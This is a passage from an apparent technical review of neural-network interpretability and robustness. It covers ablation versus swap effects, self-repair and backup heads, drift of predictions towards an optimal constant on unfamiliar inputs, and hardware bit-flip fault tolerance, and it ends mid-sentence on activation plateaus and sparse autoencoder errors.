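| Qwen2.5-7B | 2 | 18.76 | 8.46 | −4.7 | 54.9% |
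| Mistral-7B | 2 | 11.59 | 5.03 | −3.9 | 56.6% |

A full swap left the average margin positive in all four models, so a plausible wrong value in one or two neurons did not override the evidence elsewhere. Reversing the verdict required exaggerating the wrong signal beyond anything the partner statement produces.

The paper treats the last column as the share of the effect that the core carries. But on the linear account, a swap both removes the core's signal and adds its opposite, so the core would supply only half of that percentage, or 26% to 28% of the margin. This is well below the 50% required for a swap to reverse an answer.

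The table also allows a rough check of the linear assumption. Going from +1 to −1 lowered Llama's margin by 4.1 logits, and an equal step from −1 to −3 lowered it by 5.1. The second drop was 23% to 36% larger than the first across the four models, so the margin is not exactly linear. If it curves the same way between +1 and −1, a swap lowers the margin somewhat more than twice as much as a deletion does.

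### Counterweights

Other units respond when the core changes. To measure a unit's contribution at a given dose, Ahmad and colleagues first set the core to that dose. They then replaced the unit's own activation with the value it takes on the partner statement, in a model whose core they had adjusted by the same rule. The resulting fall in the margin is the unit's contribution, and it is negative if the unit was working against the verdict. Between doses of −1 and +1, most contributions lay close to a straight line:

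*E*(λ) = own + γλ.

The constant term is the unit's contribution when the core is neutral, and the slope γ is how strongly the unit responds to the core. A unit with a negative slope is a counterweight, because it supports the verdict more as the core supports it less. A unit with a positive slope is a relay, which passes on the core's signal.

Of the 81 units that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. The proportion may not hold for other units, since the experimenters chose these units for their links to words about truth. One counterweight in Gemma contributed −2.1 logits in the intact model, +1.1 after a full swap and +3.9 at a dose of −7. The base models, before instruction tuning, show the same kind of response.

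The experimenters fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at the half-doses in between. The lines explained 65% to 91% of the variation there, depending on the model. A slightly curved line fit better, so the evidence supports a smooth and nearly linear response, not an exactly linear one. Beyond full reversal the response levels off, and only 10 of the 68 units stayed on their lines.

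### The Hydra effect and backup heads

McGrath and colleagues gave self-repair its best-known name, the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads. They compared two measures of a layer's importance while their model completed factual prompts: how much the layer's output directly adds to the logit of the model's preferred token, and how much that logit falls when they swap in the layer's output from other prompts. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct contribution. It should have been at least as large, since a swap also disturbs the later layers that use the output.

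This happened because later layers changed what they added. In one example, after the experimenters replaced the output of attention layer 18, layer 20 contributed more to the preferred token, and several late MLPs that normally push that token down did so less. On average, the compensation was only partial. It did not depend on dropout, because DeepMind had trained this model without it. Dropout switches off parts of a network at random during training, which might teach the network to keep backups.

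*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for finding the components that compensate when others are removed. The method measures how much ablating a head changes the intact model's output, then repeats the measurement after removing a chosen set of other heads. A head whose effect grows is probably a backup for the removed heads.

Gong and colleagues applied this to GPT-2 small on the names task by removing the three main name movers. The margin between the right and wrong names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29 logits, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. They then removed the name movers again but held the backups at their original outputs, which lowered the margin by a further 0.57 logits. Without the backups' response, removing the name movers would therefore have lowered the margin by about 0.85 logits instead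 of 0.28, so the response prevented about two thirds of the damage.

The response depends on which heads are missing, not just on how much the model is disturbed. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, a known backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time. The figure fell to 40%, slightly worse than chance, when they removed other sets of three heads matched to the name movers in depth, damage and change of output.

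### Do backups switch on?

Gong and colleagues describe the backup heads as dormant until the main heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues argue instead that the same coupling is already at work in the intact model, and that ablation releases it without switching on any component.

A dormant backup and a counterweight are more alike than they sound. Gong and colleagues illustrate dormancy with a small model whose output is proportional to *q* + (1 − *q*)*b*, where *q* is 1 if the main path is present and 0 if it is missing, and *b* is 1 if the backup is present. Removing the backup from the intact model changes nothing, because 1 − *q* is zero. Once the main path is gone, the backup supplies the whole signal. But the backup's contribution, 1 − *q*, is a straight line in *q*, as a counterweight's would be. It is zero in the intact model because the constant term and the response to the main path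 cancel out. The contribution of a true switch would stay flat until the main signal fell below some level.

On the names task, the evidence favours the straight-line law. Ahmad and colleagues replaced the outputs of two name movers in GPT-2 small at a range of doses, using 300 sentence pairs. Of the ten later heads that these replacements could affect, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. Two others, both known backups, showed no measurable response. The tenth had a curved response, which became nearly straight when they held another head at its swapped value.

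Gong and colleagues' results also fit this. Their backups already contributed 0.57 logits in the intact model, and the response grew as they removed more name movers. Evidence from ten heads in one small model cannot settle the question in general, and Ahmad and colleagues accept that some components elsewhere may truly activate only after damage.

### Redundancy and size-matched controls

A network can also keep working after a deletion without any component changing its behaviour. In the worked example above, the answer stayed the same because the rest of the model already supported it. In *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, Kousar and Zia (2026) used 50,000 images to test what ablation damage measures in image classifiers. They replaced one block's output with its mean and recorded the resulting change in that output. As a control, they shuffled the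 numbers in that change and applied it instead, which kept its size and location but removed its relation to what the block had computed.

In the smallest MambaVision model, which mixes attention with another way of combining image patches, replacing one of the 12 blocks lowered accuracy by an average of 0.34 percentage points. The shuffled change, used as a control, did almost the same damage, with an average difference of 0.016 points. Most of the damage therefore came from disturbing the network at that place. In DeiT-Small, which uses only attention, however, the real ablation lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the control in a single layer.

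Swapping in a value from another sample did more harm than substituting the mean in 7 of MambaVision's 12 blocks and significantly less in none. On average, swaps did 0.18 points more harm, which makes them about 1.5 times as harmful. Kousar and Zia attribute this to the size of the change. A swap changes the value by the difference between two samples, while a mean changes it by one sample's distance from the average, so a swap's change is about √2, or 1.4, times as large. They had no control that matched the size of the change, however, so misleading content (spoofing) may also have contributed.

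Replacing all six attention blocks with their means caused a loss of 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from replacing each block separately. Control changes to the same blocks, shuffled but aligned with each other as the real changes were, caused a loss of 7.8 points. What the blocks compute therefore matters much more when the whole group is removed. But for pairs of neighbouring blocks, the aligned controls reproduced most of the extra loss.

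Kousar and Zia call this compensation, but it need not involve self-repair. If two blocks each supply enough evidence for the right answer, removing either one alone changes no answers but removing both changes many, even if the rest of the network doesn't respond to the removal.

### Self-repair after a swap

Self-repair accounts for much of the model's resilience on the names task, but it also compensates for swaps. McGrath and colleagues discovered the Hydra effect using swaps, although they tracked only the originally preferred token, so they did not measure whether another answer's score rose.

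The strength of the response to a full swap varied widely in the true-or-false task. Ahmad and colleagues cancelled one prominent counterweight in each of three models after swapping the core. This reduced Gemma's remaining margin by 31% on true statements and 22% on false ones, but reduced Llama's by only 1.7% on true statements. Qwen's margin on true statements rose from 1.12 to 1.50, because the cancelled unit was still working against the verdict at that dose.

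A linear self-repair response reduces the damage from a deletion and a swap by the same proportion. Suppose that counterweights cancel an amount *G* of the component's signal *S* in the intact model, leaving a net signal of *S* − *G*. A deletion then does *S* − *G* of damage instead of *S*, and a swap does 2(*S* − *G*) instead of 2*S*. The swap still does twice the damage, so this kind of self-repair makes the network more robust but doesn't explain why it handles missing signals better than wrong ones.

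The strongest counterweight on the names task, with a slope seven times the next largest, shows how this can work. It is one of the two negative name movers, heads that suppress whichever name the model is about to predict. If the name movers stop signalling "John", this head has less to suppress, and if a swap makes them signal "Mary", it should suppress "Mary" instead.

Normalisation is an exception because it aids repair more after a deletion than after a swap. When a deletion shrinks the residual stream, normalisation scales up the remaining signals. When Gong and colleagues prevented this rescaling, the backup heads' effects still grew by about 80% as much, which suggests that rescaling had caused about a fifth of the growth. A swap replaces a signal with another of similar size, so the stream need not shrink. In the swaps that Ahmad and colleagues checked, rescaling explained at most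 4.5% of the change in a counterweight's contribution.

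## When out-of-range values act as missing data

Experimenters supplied the neutral values discussed so far, by fitting a constant or calculating a midpoint, but a network can also fall back on a neutral answer by itself. Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) found in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* that as inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards the same cautious answer, whatever the input. If activations outside the normal range had this effect too, they would act as missing values, while a swap, which stays within the range, could still mislead.

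### The optimal constant solution

The cautious answer is the optimal constant solution, the single output that gives the lowest average training loss when the network has to ignore its input. For *N* training examples with correct answers *y*₁ to *y*ₙ and a loss function *L*, it is the value of *f* that minimises

(1/*N*) × [*L*(*f*, *y*₁) + … + *L*(*f*, *y*ₙ)].

It is an output, unlike Li and Janson's optimal constant, which is an activation that an experimenter writes into one component.

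Under cross-entropy, the solution is the frequency of each class in the training data, so ten equally common classes get 10% each. Under squared error, it is the average of the correct answers. For networks that predict a number with a margin of uncertainty, it is the average answer, with a margin that reflects the spread of answers across the whole training set.

Kang and colleagues trained networks on eight datasets and tested them on data that differed from the training data in a known way.

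| Training data | Unfamiliar test data |
|---|---|
| CIFAR10, small photos in ten classes | Photos with artificial corruptions of increasing strength |
| ImageNet, photos in 200 classes | Artistic renditions and sketches of the same classes |
| OfficeHome, product photos | Other photos, clip art and artworks |
| BREEDS living-17, photos of living things | Other subtypes of the same classes |
| BREEDS non-living-26, photos of objects | Other subtypes of the same classes |
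| SkinLesionPixels, medical images of skin | Images of patients from other countries |
| UTKFace, faces labelled with ages | Blurred faces |
| Amazon product reviews | Reviews by other users |

To measure unfamiliarity, they trained a second, simpler model to tell the training data from the test data. The score is the average probability this model assigns to the test data being new. It is 0.5 if the model cannot tell them apart and 1 if it always can. They then measured how far the main network's predictions were from the optimal constant solution, using KL divergence or squared error. This distance tended to be smaller when the unfamiliarity score was higher. The trend held for three loss functions and for transformers and convolutional networks.

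The networks that predict a margin of uncertainty gave wider margins on unfamiliar inputs, so at least one of their outputs grew. Shrinking outputs would make a classifier's probabilities more even, but would not explain these wider margins.

The evidence is weaker for text than for images. The only text model was DistilBERT, a small transformer, and the researchers made the shift stronger by keeping only the unfamiliar reviews that it misclassified. Models are often less confident when they are wrong, so this selection may have brought the predictions closer to the constant.

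### How the input loses its influence

A typical layer multiplies its incoming activations by a matrix of weights and adds biases, which are numbers that stay the same for every input.

1. Training leaves each weight matrix sensitive to a limited set of directions, and the activations from familiar inputs lie mostly along them.
2. An unfamiliar input produces activations that lie partly in other directions, and the multiplication discards that part. For example, if a layer responds only to the first of two numbers, (5, 0) gives a signal of 5, while (0, 5), which is just as large, gives no signal.
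3. This happens at one layer after another, so the signal shrinks on its way through the network.
4. The biases do not shrink, and they increasingly determine the output.

"Deep Neural Networks Tend to Extrapolate Predictably" reports experiments on small networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR10, then given rotated or noisy inputs. As the distortion increased, the activations in the later layers became smaller, and a smaller share of each activation lay along the directions that the weights use. Setting the activations near the end of a network to zero, which leaves only the biases, brought the output close to the optimal constant solution, the single output that minimizes average training loss when the input is ignored. A larger network trained on ImageNet showed the same two declines in its activations.

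The biases could favour any answer, so the last step does not necessarily follow from the others. For a simplified network with a single bias at the end, Kang and colleagues prove that the bias depends only on the training examples that the network classifies by the narrowest margin. The bias matches the optimal constant solution if the mix of classes among those examples resembles that of the whole training set.

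### A two-class example

Suppose 70% of the training examples belong to class A and 30% to class B, and the biases match these rates. With no signal from the input, class A gets a probability of 70%, so its logit exceeds that of class B by ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The input adds a signal to this difference, typically +5 for an example of class A and −5 for one of class B. The table shows what happens to an example of class A.

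| Signal | Logit difference | Probability of A | Cross-entropy loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, +5 | 5.85 | 99.7% | 0.003 |
| Vanished, 0 | 0.85 | 70% | 0.36 |
| Borrowed from class B, −5 | −4.15 | 1.5% | 4.17 |

When the signal vanishes, the network still gives the right answer, but with less confidence. With the borrowed signal, it gives the wrong class a probability of 98.5%. For an example of class B, the network is also wrong when the signal vanishes, because it gives class B a probability of only 30%. Over the whole training set, a network without a signal is right 70% of the time, with an average loss of 0.61. If every signal had the wrong sign, the network would always be wrong, with an average loss of 4.67.

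The fallback is reliable only if the class rates behind it still hold after deployment. If class A then made up 5% of cases, the network without a signal would still give class A a probability of 70% but would be right only 5% of the time.

An out-of-range value does not always act like a missing one. A signal of −50 is much further from the normal values than −5, but it gives the wrong class almost all of the probability. The drift occurs only when the activation points in directions that the weights ignore. A large activation in a direction the weights use has the opposite effect.

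### Where the drift fails

Adversarial inputs, which are deliberately altered to cause mistakes, are one exception. When Kang and colleagues altered handwritten digits in this way, the activations became larger at every layer and the predictions moved away from the optimal constant solution. They attribute this to the alterations aligning activations with the weights.

Accidental changes can do the same. In the network that estimates ages from faces, blurring moved predictions towards the constant, but impulse noise, which corrupts scattered pixels, moved them away. The network gave the noisy faces higher age estimates, perhaps because the noise, though unfamiliar, resembled the uneven texture that the network had learned to treat as wrinkles.

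*Exactness at Inference* (2026) adds that some networks extend their last trend in a straight line when an input is unfamiliar, so their predictions become increasingly extreme. Probabilities cannot do this because they cannot exceed 1, and normalisation limits the size of activations. According to the paper, the drift to a constant is more dangerous in one respect, because a plausible middling prediction arouses less suspicion than an extreme one.

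How useful the drift is also depends on what the network predicts. Kang and colleagues trained one to predict rewards on CIFAR10, where naming the right class earns +1, naming a wrong one earns −4 and abstaining earns 0. Guessing any of the ten classes without looking at the image has an expected reward of 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4), or −3.5, so the best constant policy is to abstain. As the images became noisier, the network abstained more often. An ordinary classifier, trained only to name the right class, almost never abstained.

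Kang and colleagues found similar trends in small networks with two kinds of normalisation and with none, which suggests that normalisation does not prevent the drift, even though it scales small vectors up. This is probably because normalisation restores a vector's length but not its direction, so most of the vector still lies outside the directions the weights respond to. If a deletion leaves a small remainder in the right direction, however, normalisation can scale that remainder back up.

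All of these experiments changed the input and let every layer process it. Editing one activation leaves the others unchanged, and they may still carry a strong signal, so the network may respond differently. The ablation results of Pochinkov and colleagues give one reason to doubt that it falls back on the class frequencies. A network that does so cannot do worse on average than one that spreads its probability evenly over the possible answers, provided the test data have the same frequencies. RoBERTa did worse than an even spread with 90% of its attention units set to zero. Their image transformer ended near the even-spread level, but it did so under every baseline.

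### How training gives absence a meaning

A network can also learn what to do without a signal. Dropout teaches this by setting randomly chosen activations to zero at each training step and scaling up the rest to compensate. Suppose that training replaces a component's output with zero with probability *p*. Let *A* be the average loss with the component intact and *Z* the average loss with zero in its place. Ignoring the scaling, training then minimises

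(1 − *p*)*A* + *pZ*.

Without dropout, *p* is zero and *Z* has no effect on training. The network may then respond to a zero in any way, because training never corrected that response. With dropout, zero comes to mean that the component provides no information, and the network learns to give the best answer it can from the remaining components. If none remain, that answer is the optimal constant solution.

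In the earlier example of a unit whose value is 4 on true statements and 2 on false ones, zero acted as an exaggerated "false". Training with dropout would discourage this. It could shift the two values to +1 and −1, which puts zero at the midpoint, or train later layers to respond to zero differently.

A network has to be trained with the kind of loss it will later undergo. A head in GPT-2 small outputs 64 numbers. If dropout zeroed each of them independently with a probability of 10%, all 64 would be zero once in 10⁶⁴ cases, so the network would almost never train with a whole head missing. Layer dropout trains the network on larger losses by skipping whole layers at random. In a transformer, a skipped layer adds nothing to the residual stream, just as in zero ablation. However, many large language models are trained without dropout, including the one in which McGrath and colleagues found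 the Hydra effect.

To train BERT, the model from which DistilBERT derives, Google selected 15% of the tokens in the training text and had the model predict the original token in every case. It replaced 80% of the selected tokens with a special mask token, which never stands for an ordinary word and so explicitly marks a word as missing. It replaced another 10% with random tokens and left the other 10% unchanged. BERT was therefore trained on wrong words as well as missing ones. A network's ability to cope with missing data depends partly on its training, which can also prepare it for some false data.

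Systems with several sensors need a similar marker. If a thermometer fails and the software fills the gap with zero, the network receives a reading of freezing point. A second input, set to 1 when the thermometer works and 0 when it fails, removes the ambiguity, but the network must be trained on examples of both. Developers can also blank out one sensor, such as a car's camera, at random during training so that the network learns to rely on the others.

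### Out-of-range values from hardware faults

Engineers also deliberately turn abnormal activations into missing ones to protect networks against hardware faults. Radiation, ageing or a low supply voltage can flip a bit in a chip. If the computer keeps running without reporting an error and produces a wrong result, engineers call it silent data corruption.

The damage depends on which bit flips. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (a power of two) and seven hold the remaining digits, called the mantissa. *RangeGuard* (Ko, Yeon and colleagues, 2026) works out how each flip changes a value *x*.

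| Flipped bit | New value | Size of the error |
|---|---|---|
| Mantissa | Slightly larger or smaller | At most half of *x* |
| Sign | −*x* | Twice *x* |
| Exponent, from 1 to 0 | *x* divided by between 2 and 2¹²⁸ | Less than *x* |
| Exponent, from 0 to 1 | *x* multiplied by between 2 and 2¹²⁸ | Practically unlimited |

Flipping an exponent bit from 1 to 0 can nearly delete a value. Flipping the sign bit reverses the value's sign, which is the same as a full swap if the two ordinary values are equal and opposite. Flipping an exponent bit from 0 to 1 can turn 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which overwhelms any other signal it is combined with.

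Range restriction catches out-of-range values. Engineers run the network on ordinary data, record the largest activation *T* in each layer, and add a check that overwrites any activation above *T*. Many image networks use ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero, so their lower limit is zero.

In *FT-ClipAct*, Hoang, Hanif and Shafique (2019) replace any activation above the limit with zero. They randomly flipped bits in the stored weights of two image classifiers, AlexNet and VGG-16, and measured accuracy on CIFAR10. At a fault rate of 10⁻⁵, or one flipped bit in 100,000, the method improved VGG-16's average accuracy by 68.92%. This appears to mean percentage points, because the 18.19% improvement reported for AlexNet at a lower fault rate corresponds to a rise from 51.16% to 69.36%. If so, the unprotected VGG-16, which is 82.8% accurate without faults, must have fallen to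 about 14% or less, close to the 10% that guessing would give.

The limit that worked best was below the largest normal activation. A lower limit stops more faults but also deletes more genuine signals, so Hoang and colleagues searched for the best compromise in each layer.

### Zero or the nearest bound

Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020), in *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, instead lower an excessive activation to the limit. They flipped single bits in the outputs of calculations in eight networks. With this correction, the share of faults that caused a wrong answer fell from 14.92% to 0.44% in the six classifiers, and the share that caused large steering errors fell from 23.76% to 2.49% in the two networks that steer cars. In one case, a fault changed the steering angle from 156.58° to −46.47°, and the correction brought it to 156.91°.

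*Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Geissler, Qutub and colleagues, 2021) compared these two rules and three others in the image classifiers ResNet-50, VGG-16 and AlexNet. The other three either work on a feature map, the grid of activations that one filter produces from an image, or estimate the value before the fault.

| Value written in place of the faulty one | Faults in weights | Faults in activations |
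|---|---|---|
| Zero | Among the best | Among the best |
| The nearest bound | Much weaker, especially in VGG-16 and AlexNet | Very effective, except in AlexNet |
| An estimate of the original (zero, 2 or the bound, depending on the size of the faulty value) | Among the best | Among the best |
| The average of the undamaged feature maps | Among the best | Weaker when there are many faults |
| A rescaled value within the normal range | Better than the bound | Weakest |

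When out-of-range values were replaced with zeros, weight faults turned right answers wrong for at most about 1% of images, and activation faults did so for fewer than 0.5%. Without protection, ten weight faults per image made at least half of the answers wrong.

The difference between setting out-of-range values to zero and setting them to the bound fits the distinction between deletion and spoofing. A faulty weight affects a whole feature map. If the check sets many of its activations to the bound, later layers receive the filter's highest normal output across a large part of the image. Each value is within the normal range, but together they indicate a feature that is not there. Zeros indicate that the filter found nothing. ReLU produces zeros all the time, so the rule does not depend on dropout to expose later layers to them.

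Chen and colleagues had rejected replacing out-of-range values with zero because it made VGG-16 get three of five inputs wrong. The five inputs were apparently fault-free and had naturally very large activations, since the team also reports that only 5 of 50,000 unseen images exceeded the limits. If so, zeroing would cause errors on 3 of 50,000 images, or 0.006%. Lowering the values to the bound left VGG-16's accuracy unchanged at 64.72%. Using the bound is therefore safer after a false alarm, but zeroing is safer after a real fault in the weights.

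They also replaced faulty values with random numbers between zero and the bound, and accuracy did not change over 1,000 faults. So a plausible wrong value is not always harmful, at least when it affects few of an image network's many activations.

Reporting that nothing is there can be dangerous, so it is not always the cautious answer for a classifier. Geissler and colleagues tested ResNet-50 on traffic-camera images of pedestrians, vehicles and empty background. In the unprotected network, activation faults most often caused other classes to be misclassified as "background", which could lead a car to ignore a pedestrian. Setting out-of-range activations to zero prevented more than 91% of the most frequent dangerous confusions of this type.

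### Why in-range faults pass

A range check compares an activation with a limit, so it cannot detect a wrong value below that limit. Such values rarely mattered in the image networks of Geissler and colleagues. When a random flip in the weights left all activations in range, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one in only 0.005% to 0.02% of cases. Only about 2% of flips pushed an activation out of range, but 89% to 98% of those made a correct answer wrong.

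The way computers store small numbers explains much of this. Most weights are close to zero, so their top exponent bit is 0 and the next few are almost always 1. Flipping the top bit gives an enormous number, which the range check catches. Flipping one of the next few shrinks the weight towards zero, which removes one small contribution among thousands. Flips in the mantissa change the weight only slightly.

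These results do not show that in-range replacements are harmless in general. A random fault alters numbers without regard to their meaning, while a swap replaces a whole vector with one that consistently represents something else. The check would not catch the swapped name mover output, because it is within the normal range.

In-range faults matter more when a small difference decides between alternatives. In *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) tested a check that needs no record of normal activations. Each output of a matrix multiplication combines a row of one matrix with a column of the other and cannot be larger than the product of their lengths, so any larger output must be an error. They compared this check with checksums, which test whether the sums of the outputs are right and so can also catch some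 smaller errors.

In four ordinary language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the size limit detected 99% as many faults as the checksums did. Both methods caught far more exponent flips than mantissa flips. Some of the faults they missed changed the generated text, partly because the KV cache carried damaged values forward to later tokens. Mixtral sends each token to a few of its specialised sub-networks, and in the calculation that chooses them, the size limit detected only 55% as many faults as the checksums did. A small error in this calculation can send a token to the wrong sub-network.

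Errors from defective hardware can be too small for even checksums to detect. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) used checksums on machines known to be faulty and found few or no errors on most of them, probably because the errors were no larger than ordinary rounding errors. *TrainSDC* (2026) tested alarms during the training of two small language models. The alarms detected 41% to 43% of the faults that affected ten numbers and 78% to 86% of those that affected 100,000.

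### Hardware faults in language models

Language models tolerate extreme values poorly. Ko and colleagues flipped random bits in the weights and activations of ResNet-50 and two Llama models. When one bit in a billion flipped, ResNet-50's accuracy was essentially unchanged, but the larger Llama model and most runs of the smaller one fell to 25%, the score expected from guessing on four-way multiple-choice questions. Part of the gap may come from size, since a model with more numbers has more flips at the same rate. But a single flip can be enough to cause a collapse. When Ko and colleagues flipped only the top exponent bit, at an average of 0.15 flips per run, 1 run in 100 still collapsed.

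The transformer design helps explain this. Suppose the residual stream at one token has 768 numbers, all about 1 in size, and a fault turns one of them into a million. Normalisation divides everything by the root-mean-square size, which is now about 36,000. The faulty number becomes 28 and the other 767 become about 0.00003. The fault has deleted almost everything the model had computed at that position and replaced it with a strong, meaningless signal. Layers only add to the residual stream, so the huge number is still there for the next layer.

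*RangeGuard*, proposed by Ko and colleagues, is more precise than clipping. It stores a short error-correcting code that records the approximate size of each number. If a fault moves a number into a different size range, the hardware replaces it with a typical value from the original range, such as 2 for anything between 2 and 4. This restores some of the lost information, whereas replacing the number with zero discards all of it. RangeGuard deliberately leaves errors within a range uncorrected. The smaller Llama model stayed accurate with one flipped bit in a million and lost a little accuracy with one in 100,000. *FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a software method, reduced silent data corruption by an average of 92.92% across seven language models, with 3.42% overhead.

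Most single-bit flips have little effect. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one random bit per run in three language models on 13 tasks. Average accuracy fell by at most 4.25 percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and 5.01 on tasks that require longer answers. They used a 16-bit format whose largest number is 65,504, so the flips could not produce the far larger values that bfloat16 allows.

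The position of the fault also mattered. In Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, faults in the activations of the first 29 layers left accuracy on science questions between 81.3% and 82.2%, while faults in the last three lowered it to between 80.2% and 80.4%. Huang and colleagues attribute the difference to later layers partly correcting earlier faults, since few layers remain to correct a fault near the end.

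Accuracy alone does not show whether a damaged model hedges, so Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026) also looked at the types of faulty answers in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*. They flipped bits in the weights of models that solve mathematics problems or write code, then sorted the faulty answers. At low fault rates, most were fluent but contained contradictions or wrong deductions. At high rates, the models produced repeated or malformed tokens. The change was abrupt in the coding task, where faulty logic was the main error up to a rate of 10⁻⁹ and all corrupted answers were garbled at higher rates.

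This looks like a progression from plausible errors to obvious ones, but the models might have made some of the logic mistakes seen at the lowest bit-flip rates anyway. A model with 7 billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so at 10⁻¹², the lowest rate in the study, only about one run in ten contains a flipped bit.

Garbled text alone does not establish whether language models fall back on the optimal constant solution, which for next-token prediction is the frequency of each token in the training text. A model that had fallen back on this solution and always chose the most probable token would repeat one common token. A model that a fault had made certain of one arbitrary token would also repeat a single token. The output probabilities would distinguish the two, because they would be spread over many tokens in the first model and concentrated on one in the second.

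## Activation plateaus and which changes a network corrects

Most of the ablations described so far replaced an activation completely. A smaller change often has little effect, because later layers largely undo it. An activation plateau is a region around an ordinary activation in which such changes barely alter the output. If networks correct meaningless errors but not meaningful ones, a plausible false signal could change the output where noise of the same size would not.

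### Rotating an activation

To find the edge of a plateau, experimenters turn an activation *a* towards a chosen direction by an angle α while keeping its length constant:

*a*(α) = cos α × *a* + sin α × |*a*| × *d*.

Here |*a*| is the length of the activation and *d* is a vector of length 1 at right angles to it. For example, turning (10, 0) by 30° towards (0, 1) gives (8.7, 5), which also has a length of 10. At 90°, none of the original direction is left. The plateau-breaking angle is the angle at which a later layer's response passes a set threshold.

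In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) turned real activations in random directions in the residual stream of GPT-2 small, after the first layer and at the last token of short passages. The KL divergence from the original predictions barely changed until the angle reached about 40°. When they started instead from artificial activations, drawn at random with the same mean and covariance as real ones, the divergence rose immediately.

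KL divergence makes plateaus look flatter than they are, because it grows with the square of small changes in the logits. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, found a step-shaped KL curve even when they changed the activation after the last layer, where no later layer could correct the change. They therefore measured how far the activation after the last layer moved. By this measure, the response rises gently inside a plateau, but more slowly around real activations than around artificial ones.

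### Stable regions

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied how a model's output changes between two real activations. One pair of prompts was "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They replaced the last token's activation after the first layer with blends of the two prompts' activations, moving from one to the other in small steps. The output changed little near either end and sharply in between. They call the areas where it changes little stable regions.

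Mixing in a little of the wrong activation therefore has little effect, but swapping it in completely makes the model give the second prompt's output. This happens because the two prompts share every earlier word, so nothing is inconsistent with the swapped activation. The wrong activation also has a plateau, so small disturbances to it have little effect.

The regions appear during training. Janiak and colleagues tested OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1,000 pairs of unrelated passages from English books. In untrained models, the output changed at an almost steady rate between the two activations. The jump became steeper as training progressed and was steeper in larger models.

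The regions also seem to follow differences in meaning. The output of the smallest Qwen2 model changed steadily between the activations for "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", which suggests that both lie in one region. This evidence is weaker because it rests largely on a few chosen examples and because the contrast between similar and dissimilar prompts was smaller in the larger Qwen2 models.

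Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation plateaus*, traced the plateaus to the MLPs of GPT-2 Large. Each layer flattened the plateaus a little more. Holding the MLP outputs constant while the activation changed removed the plateaus, but holding the attention outputs constant made little difference. The plateaus were almost identical in a version of the model without normalisation.

### Why noise might disappear

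One explanation starts from superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than there are numbers in its activations. A feature is something the network represents, such as a person's gender, and each feature has its own direction. A list of 768 numbers has room for only 768 directions at right angles to each other, so if there are more features than that, some directions must overlap. An active feature then causes slight false readings of others. A network that computes with overlapping features needs a way to suppress these false readings.

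Suppose the network filters out any feature reading below 2. A change of length 10, spread evenly over 100 features at right angles, adds only 1 to each, so the network filters it out. A change of the same length along one feature adds 10 to that feature and passes through.

Heimersheim and Mendel tested this by moving an activation towards another real activation, which should affect relatively few features. The plateau ended sooner than when they moved towards an artificial activation. When Giglemiani and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 prompts, the response rose most steeply after a change with a length of about 21 towards real activations and 26 towards artificial ones. A typical activation has a length of 56.

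However, moving from the current activation towards another one also subtracts the current one. *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2* (Lee and Heimersheim, 2024) avoided this by adding the difference between two unrelated activations. Pairs of real activations and pairs of artificial ones then changed the predictions by almost the same amount on average. Heimersheim has since added a note to the original report expressing less confidence in its result.

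### The errors of sparse autoencoders

The outcome of a dispute about sparse autoencoders also depended on the choice of control. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rebuilds an activation from a few directions in a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that these directions are the model's features. The rebuilt activation always contains some error. In early tests on GPT-2 small, this error changed the model's predictions much more than a random error of the same length did, which looked like a serious fault in the method.

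The random errors in those tests were equally likely to point in any direction, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Suppose an activation consists of 100 numbers, one of which typically varies by 10 and the rest by 1. An error of length 10 in a random direction changes each number by about 1. An error of the same length that follows the pattern of real variation changes the first number by about 7. If the model relies heavily on that number, the second error does much more damage.

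Lee and Heimersheim's control was therefore the difference between two artificial activations with realistic covariance. In GPT-2 small, these differences generally changed the predictions about as much as the autoencoders' errors did. The match was close at the layer they studied most but varied considerably between layers.

The autoencoders' errors are still not random. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), a linear formula can predict about half of the error vector from the original activation. So an error can be systematic without doing more damage than realistic noise.

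Results with the more realistic control also complicate the idea that networks correct noise but not meaningful changes. Changes along single directions from the autoencoders' dictionaries always had more effect than changes along fully random ones. Compared with realistic noise, they had more effect for some autoencoders and less for others.

### One direction against a mixture of two

*Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) avoids having to choose the right noise by comparing meaningful directions with mixtures of those directions. If a network is especially sensitive to features, a change along one feature should end the plateau sooner than an equally large change split between two.

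They turned activations at an early layer, usually layer 2, and measured how far the activation moved at the second-to-last layer. Each result is the median over 30 short passages. For every pair of directions, they found the plateau-breaking angle along each direction alone and along a range of mixtures. Write *x* and *y* for the amounts of change along the two directions when the plateau breaks, each as a fraction of the amount needed when that direction is used alone. The results fit the curve

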